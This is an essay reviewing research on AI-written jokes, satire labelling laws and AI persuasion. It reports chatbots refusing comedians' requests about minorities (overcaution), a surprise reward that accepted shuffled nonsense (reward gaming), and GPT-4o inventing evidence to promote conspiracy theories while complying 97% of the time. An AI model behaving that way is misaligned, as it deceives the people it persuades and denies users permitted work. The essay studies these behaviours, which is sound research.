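The two ways of measuring toxicity gave very different results. The specialized classifier marked about 71% of the ordinary completions as toxic, and the language model marked about 35%. In a further test, a language-model rater marked more than 80% of serious news headlines as toxic. It may be labeling grim subjects as toxic, which would make a correlation between its labels and humor hard to interpret.

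The humor scores have problems too. Predicted scores correlated at about 0.5 with the logarithm of real upvotes, so they account for roughly a quarter of its variation. The language model called most jokes hilarious, including most of the clean ones, so its ratings do little to distinguish good jokes from excellent ones.

The choice of setups also favors the harmful jokes. All 10,000 setups came from jokes whose original punchline relied on a stereotype. This was a sensible way to test whether the models would produce harmful jokes, but a setup written to lead up to a stereotype may have few good clean endings. We can therefore infer little about ordinary requests for a joke from the finding that over half of the completions were stereotypical.

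The experiment that comes closest to measuring the loss of humor required two models to complete jokes without being offensive. This removed some of the stereotypes but hardly any of the toxicity. Dogra and colleagues give no humor scores for these jokes, so it is unclear whether they were less funny.

### Headlines with the joke edited out

For human judgments, Dogra and colleagues used headlines from *Getting Serious about Humor* (Horvitz, Chen and colleagues, 2024). It built on an online game in which players turned headlines from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, into serious ones with as few changes as possible. For example, "Scientists Discover Delicious New Species" becomes plausible news when a player deletes "Delicious". Horvitz and colleagues had American students rate the headlines. The students found 24% of the originals funny, rather than just slightly funny, and 7% of the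 players' versions. GPT-4 removed jokes at least as well as the players did, but wrote them less well than *The Onion*.

Players changed about three words per headline on average. If humor often depends on so few words, deleting an offensive word may also delete the joke. But the crucial word in the species headline does not insult anyone.

Horvitz and colleagues also had language models turn serious headlines into satire. Dogra and colleagues checked these for stereotypes, which appeared in about 9% of the serious headlines and 14–18% of the satirical ones. They then split the satire by whether the students had found it funny. Their percentages correspond to 25 stereotypical headlines out of 117 funny ones, and 21 out of 158 unfunny ones, or 21% against 13%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in thirteen, even if we treat every headline as independent. For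 toxicity there was almost no gap, at 85% and 84%. So there is a hint that people find stereotypical satire funnier, but 92 of the 117 funny headlines contained no stereotype that the detector could find. (Satire can also do harm without any stereotype, if readers take it for fact.)

Edited pairs like these could help test whether jokes stay funny when the offence is removed. Horvitz and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 often refused to write jokes on offensive topics but readily edited out humor and offensiveness together. For this test, someone would instead have to edit out only the offence, try to keep the joke, and have people rate both versions. Horvitz and colleagues warn that the same pairs could also be used to train a model to write offensive jokes.

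### How people rate offensive jokes

A much larger set of human ratings shows the opposite pattern to the language models' scores. In *SemEval-2021 Task 7*, Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2021) describe HaHackathon, a competition to build programs that detect humor and offence. They collected 8,000 tweets and 2,000 short jokes. Half of the short jokes made fun of a group often targeted by hate speech, and the other half mentioned such a group without mocking it. Twenty Americans aged 18 to 70 rated each text.

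The raters agreed far more about offence than about humor. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.518 for offence and 0.124 for humor. With agreement on humor that low, an average humor score mostly hides differences in taste.

In a later analysis, *Don't Take it Personally*, Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2022) compared ratings of funniness and offence across 6,918 humorous texts. Funniness had a correlation of −0.13 with general offence (whether a text attacks a group or would upset many people) and −0.19 with personal offence (whether the rater felt hurt, personally or on somebody else's behalf). The link was stronger among older raters. Men's funniness ratings had almost no relation to general offence but fell with personal offence, while women's fell with both.

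For two jokes, whichever sex was more offended was also less amused. In one, a man says he helps blind kids and turns out to mean "blind" as a verb. Women rated it 2.2 for offence and 1.3 for humor, while men rated it 0.17 and 2.0. Men were more offended than women by a joke set outside a gay bar (2.4 against 0.85) and less amused by it (1.6 against 2.6). Meaney and colleagues picked both jokes from the texts on which men and women disagreed most about offence, so they are extreme cases.

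Toxicity in Dogra and colleagues' study was a label attached to the text, whereas offence here was a reaction in the reader. The negative correlation therefore doesn't show that they got the sign wrong or that offence spoils jokes. Benign-violation theory predicts that people who take offence will laugh less, because they no longer see the violation as harmless. The same stereotype might still get extra laughs from people who don't mind it. A small negative correlation over a mixed audience is compatible with both effects, and it doesn't show how funny the offensive jokes would have been without the offence.

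### Jokes with the offence filtered out

For *CleanComedy* (2024), Vikhorev, Galimzianova and colleagues filtered a large collection of English and Russian jokes. They removed duplicates and corrupted text, then jokes that a toxicity classifier flagged, then political, racist and insulting jokes. Finally, they dropped whole topics, including religion, funerals, disabilities and divorce. About 44,000 English and 41,000 Russian jokes remained. In each language, volunteers rated 100 jokes from before the toxicity filters and 100 from the clean set.

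| Jokes | Funniness (1 to 5) | Rated inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
| English, unfiltered | 2.72 | 26% |
| English, clean | 2.96 | 11% |
| Russian, unfiltered | 2.77 | 21% |
| Russian, clean | 2.84 | 11% |

The volunteers rated the clean jokes at least as funny in both languages and found about half as many of them inappropriate. The differences in funniness were small, and with about 300 ratings per group, chance could easily explain the Russian difference and might just explain the English one. Almost none of the volunteers were native English speakers, so they may have missed some of the wordplay and insults.

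This is good evidence that clean jokes of average quality are easy to find. But the clean set contains different jokes, not repaired versions of the offensive ones, so it doesn't show what removing the offense does to a joke. Crude jokes may spread for reasons other than quality, in which case a filter that removes them also removes a lot of bad writing. Averages also don't show what happens among the very best jokes, where Freud expected the victim to matter.

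Vikhorev and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on the clean jokes, but in English it did worse than the ordinary instruction-following version of the same model, which had not seen them. The trained model's jokes scored 2.11 for funniness, and volunteers found 13% of them inappropriate, compared with 2.65 and 4% for the ordinary version. The researchers suggest that the Russian jokes from their models may have bored people because they were so clean, but the human-written clean jokes were not boring by the same measure. A weak model or too little training seems a more likely cause. GPT-4o, with no special training in humor, did about as well as the clean human jokes in English, scoring 3.02 for funniness with 9% inappropriate. In Russian it scored 2.38 for funniness, well below the human jokes.

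### Filters that miss harm and remove humor

A filter can remove only the harmful jokes that its detector recognizes. *Harm or Humor* divides harmful jokes into overt ones, which contain plain abuse or graphic content, and covert ones, whose harm a listener has to infer. In one covert example, which contains no rude words, a man says his wife is like treasure because anyone who wants to find her will need a map and a shovel. Of the 2,000 English jokes in the collection, annotators labeled 802 as covertly harmful and 281 as overtly harmful.

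GPT-5.2, the best of the models tested on text, recognized 88% of the covertly harmful jokes in English and 72% in Arabic. Llama 3.1 8B recognized 31% of the English ones. Images were harder, and GPT-5.2 recognized only half of the covertly harmful English memes, compared with 89% of the overt ones. A developer who penalizes detected offence could therefore end up with a model that insinuates instead of using slurs. The annotators' guideline was also broad, treating a joke as safe only if it is free of sensitive themes, so a gentle joke about death could count as harmful.

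Comedians complained of the opposite error when they tried the chatbots of 2023. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), Mirowski, Love and colleagues held workshops in which twenty professional comedians who already used AI in their work spent about 45 minutes writing with ChatGPT or Google's Bard. They mostly enjoyed it, but few were proud of the results, and one compared the output to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". The tools averaged 54.6 out of 100 on an index of creative support where 50 is mediocre.

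Some of the comedians blamed the safety filters. The chatbots refused to write material about certain minorities, even for comedians who belonged to them, which participants called censorship. Comedians often distinguish punching up, which mocks the powerful, from punching down, which mocks people with less power than the audience. A filter that reacts to words or topics cannot distinguish the two. It also lacks the context of a comedy club, where a performer may use a slur for their own group and the audience understands why.

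If the comedians were right, the filters were removing jokes that did little harm. But nobody in the workshops tried the same chatbots without filters, so we can't tell how much of the blandness came from moderation and how much from models that weren't very good at comedy. Mirowski and colleagues thought that more elaborate prompting might have produced better material.

### Training a model to be funny

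More recently, researchers have looked for comic material other than offence. For *HumorGen* (2026), Ajayi and Mitra had a language model write jokes as six comic characters, including an Absurdist and a Cynic, and fine-tuned a small model on the results. The small model outperformed larger general-purpose models. Two further methods, which trained it to prefer better jokes over worse ones, added nothing, and Ajayi and Mitra conclude that well-chosen examples matter more than the training algorithm or model size. This is encouraging for anyone who wants clean jokes, since a developer can choose characters whose humor needs no victim. An Absurdist seems safer than a Cynic. Comparing models trained on each would directly estimate how much having a victim adds to the humor.

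Rewarding surprise is less promising. In *Comedic Fool's Gold* (Larson, 2026), an automatic reward for surprising replies accepted replies with their words shuffled as readily as witty ones. Adding a filter for fluent language removed the shuffled replies but also some of the witty ones. Larson tried predicting the audience's laughter instead, but signs of laughter in the conversation itself could inflate the prediction. After several repairs, reinforcement learning improved the overall score, but the gain in humor fell short of the target Larson had set in advance.

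The shuffled replies are a problem for the simplest form of incongruity theory. Nonsense and insults out of nowhere are surprising, but neither is funny unless the listener can make some sense of it. A developer who wants to replace a stereotype with another source of surprise therefore needs one that fits the setup, as the bartender fits the pun on "bar".

### What disparaging jokes do to their listeners

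A joke may do more damage when nobody takes offence. *Harm or Humor* cites research by the psychologist Thomas Ford and colleagues, who found that jokes that disparage a group can relax norms against prejudice and make listeners more tolerant of discrimination. They call this effect "prejudice-releasing". On this account, listeners infer from the joke that nobody present will take discrimination seriously, so those who already hold a prejudice feel freer to act on it. The joke need not give anyone a new belief about the group. Ford and colleagues also argue that some groups are more vulnerable to the effect than others.

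It is less clear how large or lasting the effect is outside the laboratory. Many social psychology findings from the same period shrank or vanished when other teams repeated the experiments, so this one needs large replications before anyone relies on it to decide which jokes to remove. Ratings of offence can't replace those replications, because an audience that has relaxed its norms will report that it wasn't offended.

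If Ford and colleagues are right, the humor and harm of a disparaging joke are more closely linked than the toy model allows. A listener has to see the insult as harmless to find the joke funny, and seeing it as harmless also weakens the norm against such insults. A comedian who makes the insult seem more acceptable can then get a bigger laugh and do more damage. Puns don't have this problem, because becoming more tolerant of double meanings harms nobody. Jokes against the powerful may avoid it too, but only if the audience agrees on who is powerful. Philosophers separately dispute whether cruelty can make a joke better as a joke, which measuring laughter would not resolve.

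## Can satire be labelled as satire and still work?

Satire can mislead people without offending anyone. In 2012 *The Onion* named Kim Jong-un the sexiest man alive, and the website of the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, reported the award as news. A "satire" label would probably have prevented the mistake. Satirists object that labels spoil the joke.

### How parody works

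Most of the dispute concerns parody, the kind of satire that imitates its target by copying a familiar form, such as a news report or a campaign advertisement. Readers recognize the form and start reading as they would the real thing. Then they reach a detail too absurd to be genuine, reconsider what they have read and take it as a joke. The Kim Jong-un article borrowed the form of a celebrity magazine's annual award, and its praise was close to what North Korean state media print in earnest.

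When satire imitates its subject more closely, it sets up the joke better but makes the absurd detail easier to miss, and readers who miss it come away with a false belief. These are mostly not the readers who laugh, so the joke doesn't depend on a lasting false belief and at most needs one that lasts a few seconds.

Satire may not need to fool its readers at all. Regular readers of *The Onion* know that an article is a joke before they start it, and they laugh anyway. Perhaps they play along, as a theatre audience does, in which case a label tells them nothing new. A label would weaken a parody more if it depends on readers taking it seriously at first.

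AI has made voice imitation better. A human impressionist usually sounds slightly off, so listeners can tell it's an impression. A cloned voice may not have such flaws, leaving listeners to recognize the joke from the words alone.

### The Onion's case against disclaimers

*The Onion* defended unlabelled satire in an October 2022 brief to the US Supreme Court supporting Anthony Novak. In 2016, Novak ran a Facebook page that imitated the one run by the police department in Parma, Ohio. The page was up for about 12 hours and had half a dozen posts, including a job advertisement that strongly encouraged minorities not to apply. Police arrested Novak, and he spent four days in jail. The department claimed that people were confusing his posts with real police information, according to Engadget's *'The Onion' filed a real brief with the Supreme Court*. A jury acquitted Novak, who then sued the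 officers and the city.

In the brief, *The Onion* argues that parody works by tricking people into thinking it is real and then letting them discover the trick. To demonstrate, it turns a sober legal argument without warning into mockery of lawyers' fondness for Latin, then remarks that announcing this in advance would have spoiled the joke. It also argues that a reasonable reader can recognize parody without a disclaimer. Both claims can be true only if nearly everyone sees through the trick quickly, and the *People's Daily* did not see through it.

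The demonstration is funny, and a warning would probably have weakened it. But it is one example, chosen by professional satirists who had a stake in the answer, and it relies on surprise more than most of what *The Onion* publishes. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2023, leaving in place a ruling that the officers were immune from Novak's suit.

### Laws that require a label

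The argument returned to court in 2024 over a video about Kamala Harris, then a presidential candidate. Christopher Kohls, who makes political satire under the name "Mr Reagan", had produced a mock campaign advertisement narrated by an AI imitation of Harris's voice, which says she was selected as "the ultimate diversity hire". On September 17, California's governor signed AB 2839, a law against realistic fake media likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It exempted satire and parody only if they carried a notice that the material had been manipulated for that purpose. Kohls sued within minutes, and the Babylon Bee, a satirical website, later joined the case, *Kohls v. Bonta*.

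Judge John Mendez ruled for the satirists on August 29, 2025. His *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) gives several reasons that have little to do with jokes. The law punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. It let almost anyone who received a video sue over it. Its test of likely harm was too vague, since the same fake might win a candidate some votes and lose others.

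Mendez concluded that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke." He wrote that the disclaimer would often fill the whole screen and drown out the satirists' message, and he cited an earlier ruling against a San Francisco warning that would have taken up 20% of an advertisement.

That sentence covers labels of every size, although the notice in the case was enormous. Mendez relied on the legal presumption that speakers know better than the government how to say what they want to say, and he cited no measurement of how funny a labelled parody is. Kohls had put a parody label of his own choosing on the Harris video, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a history of the case by his lawyers.

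California asked the court to strike out only the rule on the label's size. Mendez refused because the law would then require labels on satire but not on fakes made to deceive, which are arguably more harmful. That is a reason to reject this particular law, but it doesn't show whether a small label spoils a joke.

Hawaii's Act 191 required a notice throughout a video, in letters at least as large as the largest other text, and a spoken notice at the beginning and end of an audio recording. Anyone who altered existing media also had to cite the original. Judge Shanlyn Park struck down this law too, on January 30, 2026, and repeated Mendez's sentence about killing the joke, as The Federalist's *In a Big Win for Free Speech, Judge Blocks Hawaii Law* (2026) reports.

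The California order stops the state from enforcing AB 2839 against the people and companies who sued, but does not mention anyone else. Mendez also struck down a companion law, AB 2655, which would have made large platforms block deceptive election content. He ruled that Section 230, the federal law that limits platforms' liability for what users post, overrode it. California appealed in September 2025, and both sides had filed briefs by March 2026. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* describes X, the Babylon Bee and others asking the appeals court to keep AB 2655 blocked.

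### The case for protecting voters

California's best example of the danger was a set of automated phone calls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's encouraged people not to vote. California's expert said that political deepfakes could keep people from voting and weaken their trust in the result. The expert also argued that such fakes are memorable and spread too fast for a government to correct them. The state said that a voter could have concluded the Harris video was real.

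Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in preventing this. He ruled against the state because it had not shown that milder measures would fail. Those measures included user-written fact-checks, public education and a narrower law against false information about when and where to vote. Park reasoned similarly in Hawaii. Experts on both sides agreed that teaching people to spot fakes would help, and the state's expert objected mainly to the expense, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026).

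A narrower law would deal with the New Hampshire calls, since false voting instructions are not parody. The Harris video is a harder case. Elon Musk, who owns X, shared it without repeating that it was a parody, and his post received more than 100 million views. A label is easily lost this way unless it appears in the picture itself. Fact-checks also tend to come after many people have watched.

California weakened its position by arguing that the law did not cover the satirists' videos because parody is not presented as authentic. In reply, Judge Mendez quoted the state's earlier admission about the Harris video. Still, one voter can mistake a video for a real recording of Harris even when another finds it an obvious joke.

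### What labels do to belief

Some people mistake satire for fact, though fewer than believe falsehoods from other misleading sources. The communication researchers Kelly Garrett, Robert Bond and Shannon Poulsen surveyed Americans in 2019 about political falsehoods that were circulating online. At least 15% of Republicans confidently believed each of eight falsehoods, out of 23 that had started as Babylon Bee articles. Almost one in eight Democrats was certain that Kellyanne Conway, an adviser to President Trump, had questioned the value of the rule of law, a claim that came from *The Onion*.

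Garrett and Poulsen tested labels in two experiments, published as *Flagging Facebook Falsehoods* (2019). In the first, 218 people stated their beliefs in one session and saw inaccurate political posts in another. Some posts carried a warning from fact-checkers, some a warning from other users, and some a notice that the publisher described itself as a source of humor. The humor notice made people less likely to believe the post and less willing to share it, especially if they had been inclined to believe it. The two warnings had no detectable benefit. A second experiment with 610 people gave similar results.

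People also saw the source of a labelled story as less credible and valued the warning, according to Ohio State News' *Too many people think satirical news is real*. Garrett suspects that the humor label works because people learn from it why the claim is false, whereas they learn from a fact-checker's warning only that the claim is false. But larger experiments by other researchers have found that fact-checkers' warnings do reduce belief. It is therefore less certain that the humor label works better than those warnings than that it works at all.

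### Viewers who mistake the target

A viewer can know that a program is comedy and still misunderstand whom it is mocking. On *The Colbert Report*, Stephen Colbert played a blustering conservative pundit to ridicule such pundits. For *The Irony of Satire* (2009), Heather LaMarre, Kristen Landreville and Michael Beam showed 332 people a clip of the program. Liberals and conservatives found Colbert about equally funny. Liberals were more likely to say he was using satire and was not serious, while conservatives were more likely to say he only pretended to be joking and meant what he said.

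A label would not have helped much here, because viewers who think the joking is a pretence can dismiss the word "satire" as part of the act. The result also complicates the usual account of parody, in which the audience finally sees through the character, because many of the conservatives apparently enjoyed the program without doing so. They may have been laughing at Colbert's liberal guests instead of at the joke he intended.

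Neil Vidmar and Milton Rokeach had found something similar in *Archie Bunker's Bigotry* (1974). The American sitcom *All in the Family* set Archie Bunker, a bigoted working man, against his liberal son-in-law, Mike, and its makers meant viewers to laugh at Archie. Vidmar and Rokeach surveyed 237 American teenagers and a smaller sample of Canadian adults. The more prejudiced viewers were more likely to admire Archie over Mike and to think Archie won the arguments. The researchers concluded that tolerant viewers enjoyed the program as satire, while bigoted viewers enjoyed it because they thought Archie was telling the truth.

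They suspected that the program was reinforcing prejudice. Their survey cannot show this, because it did not measure whether anyone's views changed, and people who already agreed with Archie would side with him anyway. Every viewer already knew that *All in the Family* was a comedy, so no label could have corrected the misreading. The writers could have made Archie lose more plainly, but that might have turned the program into a lecture.

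### Whether a label makes parody less funny

The experiments on belief did not test whether labels make satire less funny, which is what the satirists worry about. Garrett and Poulsen measured belief, willingness to share and attitudes to the warnings. People were less willing to share labelled posts, but this may be because they enjoyed the posts less or because those who would have shared them as news no longer had a reason to.

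Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people see a parody, 950 get the joke and 50 believe it, and that a label would cut the believers to 20. If the label makes the joke 5% less funny for the 950, it prevents 30 false beliefs but loses the equivalent of about 48 laughs. If it makes the joke half as funny, it prevents the same 30 false beliefs but loses 475 laughs. Some of the 30 may now laugh too, which would reduce the loss a little. A legislator might accept the first tradeoff and refuse the second, but an experiment that measures only belief would produce the same result in both cases.

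To measure how much labels weaken satire, researchers could show different groups the same video with no label, a small label, a label as large as California required, or a label that appears only at the end. California's label would have covered the picture as well as giving away the joke. Another group should therefore see a caption of the same size that doesn't reveal that the video is satire, to show how much of the loss comes from covering the picture alone.

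Gorenz (2024) used a related method in three experiments on authenticity in comedy. In the third, 235 people read jokes described as written by the comedian, by other writers or by an AI. Gorenz rotated these descriptions across the jokes so that differences in joke quality would not favor any one description. The same approach would suit satire labels. But learning who wrote a joke is different from learning that a text is a joke, so we could not infer from an effect of authorship how much a satire label would weaken the satire.

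A label at the end looks promising for video. Viewers are still fooled at first, and the label corrects their belief a minute later, as hidden-camera programs do when they tell the victim about the prank. But viewers who stop early never see the label, and it is little use for headlines, which many people read without opening the article. For a headline from a well-known satirical publication, a small label at the start probably does little damage to the joke, because most regular readers already know it is satire.

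### Harm to the person mocked

In 1983 the pornographic magazine *Hustler* printed a mock liquor advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the bottom labelled it a parody not to be taken seriously. Falwell sued, and the jury rejected his libel claim because it decided that nobody could reasonably have understood the advertisement as fact. It still awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress, but the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award in 1988. The label may have kept readers from believing the advertisement, but it did not prevent Falwell's humiliation.

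Ridicule can also damage a person's reputation among readers who know they are reading satire. Kellogg Insight's *Does Satire Soften the Blow of Criticism* reports a series of experiments in which Hooria Jazaieri and Derek Rucker found that satire hurt its target's reputation more than direct criticism did. They argue that satire dehumanizes people by making them a punchline, and they identified at least one intervention that might reduce this effect.

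The comparison is hard to make fairly because satire exaggerates. A satirical piece may accuse its target of something worse than the matching criticism does, so part of the extra damage could come from the harsher accusation rather than the humor. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a third version that makes the exaggerated accusation without humor, though readers might not believe it.

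People can also disagree about whether a damaged reputation counts as harm. A satirist who mocks a corrupt mayor wants voters to think less of the mayor, and the satire fails if they don't. The damage is therefore close to being the wanted quality itself. Dehumanization is easier to object to, because it makes a person seem more contemptible than their actions warrant. It may also be easier to remove. A satirist could mock the mayor's bribes but not the mayor's weight, and readers could then say whether the piece was less funny and whether they thought any better of the mayor as a human being. Satire may also harm people who have done nothing wrong, as when a language model uses a stereotype in a satirical headline.

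## Does persuading people require telling them falsehoods?

In Plato's *Gorgias*, the rhetorician Gorgias boasts that he has talked patients into treatments their doctors could not get them to accept. Socrates replies that a speaker can be more persuasive than a doctor about health only to people who know no medicine. He classes rhetoric as a form of flattery and compares it to cookery, which pleases people without any knowledge of what is good for them. If he is right, whether a speech persuades people depends little on whether it is true.

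Aristotle argued in the *Rhetoric* that people can misuse almost every good thing, including strength, health, wealth and military skill, so the possibility of misuse doesn't make rhetoric bad. He also held that true and just positions are naturally easier to argue for than their opposites. Language models have made this second claim much easier to test. Researchers can tell the same model to argue for either side of a question in thousands of conversations, then check its claims.

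### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways persuasion can do harm. Process harm comes from the method, such as deceiving people or exploiting their fears. Outcome harm comes from what people then believe or do. A doctor who invents a statistic to frighten a patient into taking a useful drug causes process harm, even though the outcome is good. A financial adviser who honestly recommends a fund that later collapses causes outcome harm through a fair process.

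Fact-checking what a persuader said therefore measures only part of the harm. It misses flattery and pressure, and it doesn't reveal whether the listener came away with a true belief.

How much persuasiveness people lose by being honest depends on why persuasion and falsehood occur together. If false claims persuade better than true ones, giving them up will make a persuader considerably less persuasive. But perhaps a persuader who tries harder simply makes more claims of every sort, and some of them turn out to be wrong. In that case the errors are a by-product, and a more careful persuader might avoid them.

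### Persuading with facts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments in Britain with a combined sample size of 76,977 for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

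The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight prompts. In the basic one, they told it only to be as persuasive as it could. In others, they suggested telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or drawing out the listener's views before arguing. The information prompt, in which they asked for facts and evidence, worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.3. Moral appeals and drawing people out both did worse than the basic prompt. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point.

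Hackenburg and colleagues then had GPT-4o extract every checkable claim from the conversations, 466,769 in all. A version of the model with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted anything above 50 as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers also assessed 198 of the messages. Their claim counts correlated with the model's at 0.87, and their accuracy ratings at 0.84.

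Information density is the number of checkable claims in a conversation, whether true or false. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The overall correlation between density and persuasion was 0.76, though the data were compatible with anything from 0.05 to 0.99.

Since the researchers randomized the prompts and not the number of claims, the information prompt could have worked in some other way, perhaps by making the model sound more expert. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), a study of elections in three countries, supports the simpler explanation. It found that chatbots won people over mainly with relevant facts and evidence, not with sophisticated psychological techniques. Chatbots that were kept from using facts and evidence had less than half the effect,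 PsyPost reports. The chatbots also had more influence when they discussed a candidate's policies than the candidate's personality, according to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

A more recent experiment limited how fast the AI could supply information. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) set AI models against elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. The AI won by 4.6 points, and still led by 4.1 after the debaters had practised against it and studied what it would have said in their place. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

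### Why the more persuasive models were less accurate

Persuading people doesn't require false claims. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims counted as accurate. However, changes that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Under the information prompt, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

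Changes to the models themselves mostly followed the same pattern.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate share of claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting replies with a reward model | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.3 | +4.9 |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

The first two rows describe open models from the Llama family. For the first, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest score. For the second, they fine-tuned the models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This made the models more accurate without a detectable change in persuasion, so their earlier, higher error rate had not made them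 more persuasive.

The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training in the researchers' data moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. In conversations using these combinations, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, almost twice the average share.

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o also made more claims under the information prompt, over 25 per conversation compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. At the accuracy rates above, that is roughly 16 accurate claims and 9 or 10 inaccurate ones per conversation, compared with at most 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate. The added persuasion could have come from the additional accurate claims or the additional inaccurate ones.

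### Whether the false claims do the persuading

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. Its claims became less accurate, but it persuaded people slightly less than under the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. The test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, which is half an extra inaccurate claim in a conversation with 20 claims. Even if false claims were several times as persuasive as true ones, an increase that small would hardly have affected the results.

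Their other test is more informative. They compared persuasion with the number of inaccurate claims across all the experimental conditions, while holding the total number of claims fixed. This estimates what happens when a persuader replaces a true claim with a false one. The replacement was not associated with significantly more persuasion in any of the three experiments.

The debating experiments gave a similar result. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and listeners seemed unable to tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' impressions that their partner had "lied or made things up".

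The election study also gives little reason to think that falsehood helps. In all three countries, models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. But a referee mentions in the paper's published peer-review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, that accuracy did not correlate with persuasive success. The referee complained that the evidence on strategies was correlational, and suggested deliberately adding or removing misinformation to test its effect.

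If true and false claims persuade equally well, a persuader who can find a true claim to replace each false one loses no persuasive effect, but deleting false claims without replacing them reduces it. If each claim really adds 0.3 points, deleting the 9 or 10 false claims from a typical information-prompted GPT-4o conversation would reduce its effect by nearly 3 points, over a quarter of that prompt's average effect.

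However, there may not always be enough true claims. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where several of the researchers work, suggests as one possible explanation that models run out of reliable facts. A model arguing for a new railway might begin with journey times and passenger numbers that it knows well. If asked for more evidence, it might move on to details it remembers badly, such as the cost of a comparable line abroad, and eventually to figures that merely sound right. Each new claim still helps to persuade but is less likely to be true than the last. AISI stresses that the results don't imply that inaccurate claims persuade better.

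On this account, a model with more factual knowledge should be able to make more claims before its accuracy suffers. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, gave the same information prompt to a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, which argued with 1,500 British adults about 60 of the original issues. The model made about two checkable claims per message, nearly three times the average in the 2025 experiments. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no disclosure about the chatbot.

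This fits the earlier finding that chatbots persuade by supplying a lot of information, but a model can make many claims without making accurate ones. To test AISI's explanation, researchers could check whether accuracy falls as a conversation goes on, and whether it falls later for models with more factual knowledge. The comparison with the older models isn't exact, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which people had proved easy to persuade. Their conversations were also short, with a median of seven claims, and a model is less likely to run out of facts over seven claims than over 25.

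### Arguing for something false

Supporters and opponents of a new railway can both cite true facts. Someone who wants to convince people that the moon landings were fake has far fewer to cite, so persuasion might depend more on falsehoods in that case.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers accepted only ratings between 25 and 75. A language model then argued for or against the theory, at random, and participants rated their belief again. About 91% of the theories in the first three experiments were false, according to the researchers' automated fact-check.

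The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without most of its safeguards, and the second used the standard version. In both, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. The third also used the standard version, but with instructions to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Model | Belief after promotion | Belief after debunking | False claims in promotion | False claims in debunking |
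|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

When the model was allowed to lie, its arguments for conspiracy theories raised belief about as much as its arguments against them lowered it. Participants also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and said they learned more from them. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made little difference, since the standard model complied with requests to promote the theories 97% of the time.

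Telling the model to be accurate cut the effect of promoting the conspiracy theory by almost two-thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. Only 4.5% of the standard model's claims had been false when it was debunking, so there were few false claims to remove. Although the model was equally free to invent evidence on both sides, it did so about five times as often when arguing for the conspiracy theory. This fits the idea that models make things up when they run short of facts, which happens sooner when the conclusion is false.

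Part of the drop in promotion came from the 14.8% of promotion conversations in which the model did not really try to promote the theory. It often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out accurate information, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. Where it did try, promotion kept 64% of its earlier effect, or about 7.6 points. Honesty therefore reduces the effect of a promoter who keeps arguing for the theory by closer to a third than two-thirds. The true loss may be larger than a third, because the model probably kept arguing for a theory more often when it had some suspicious-looking facts behind it.

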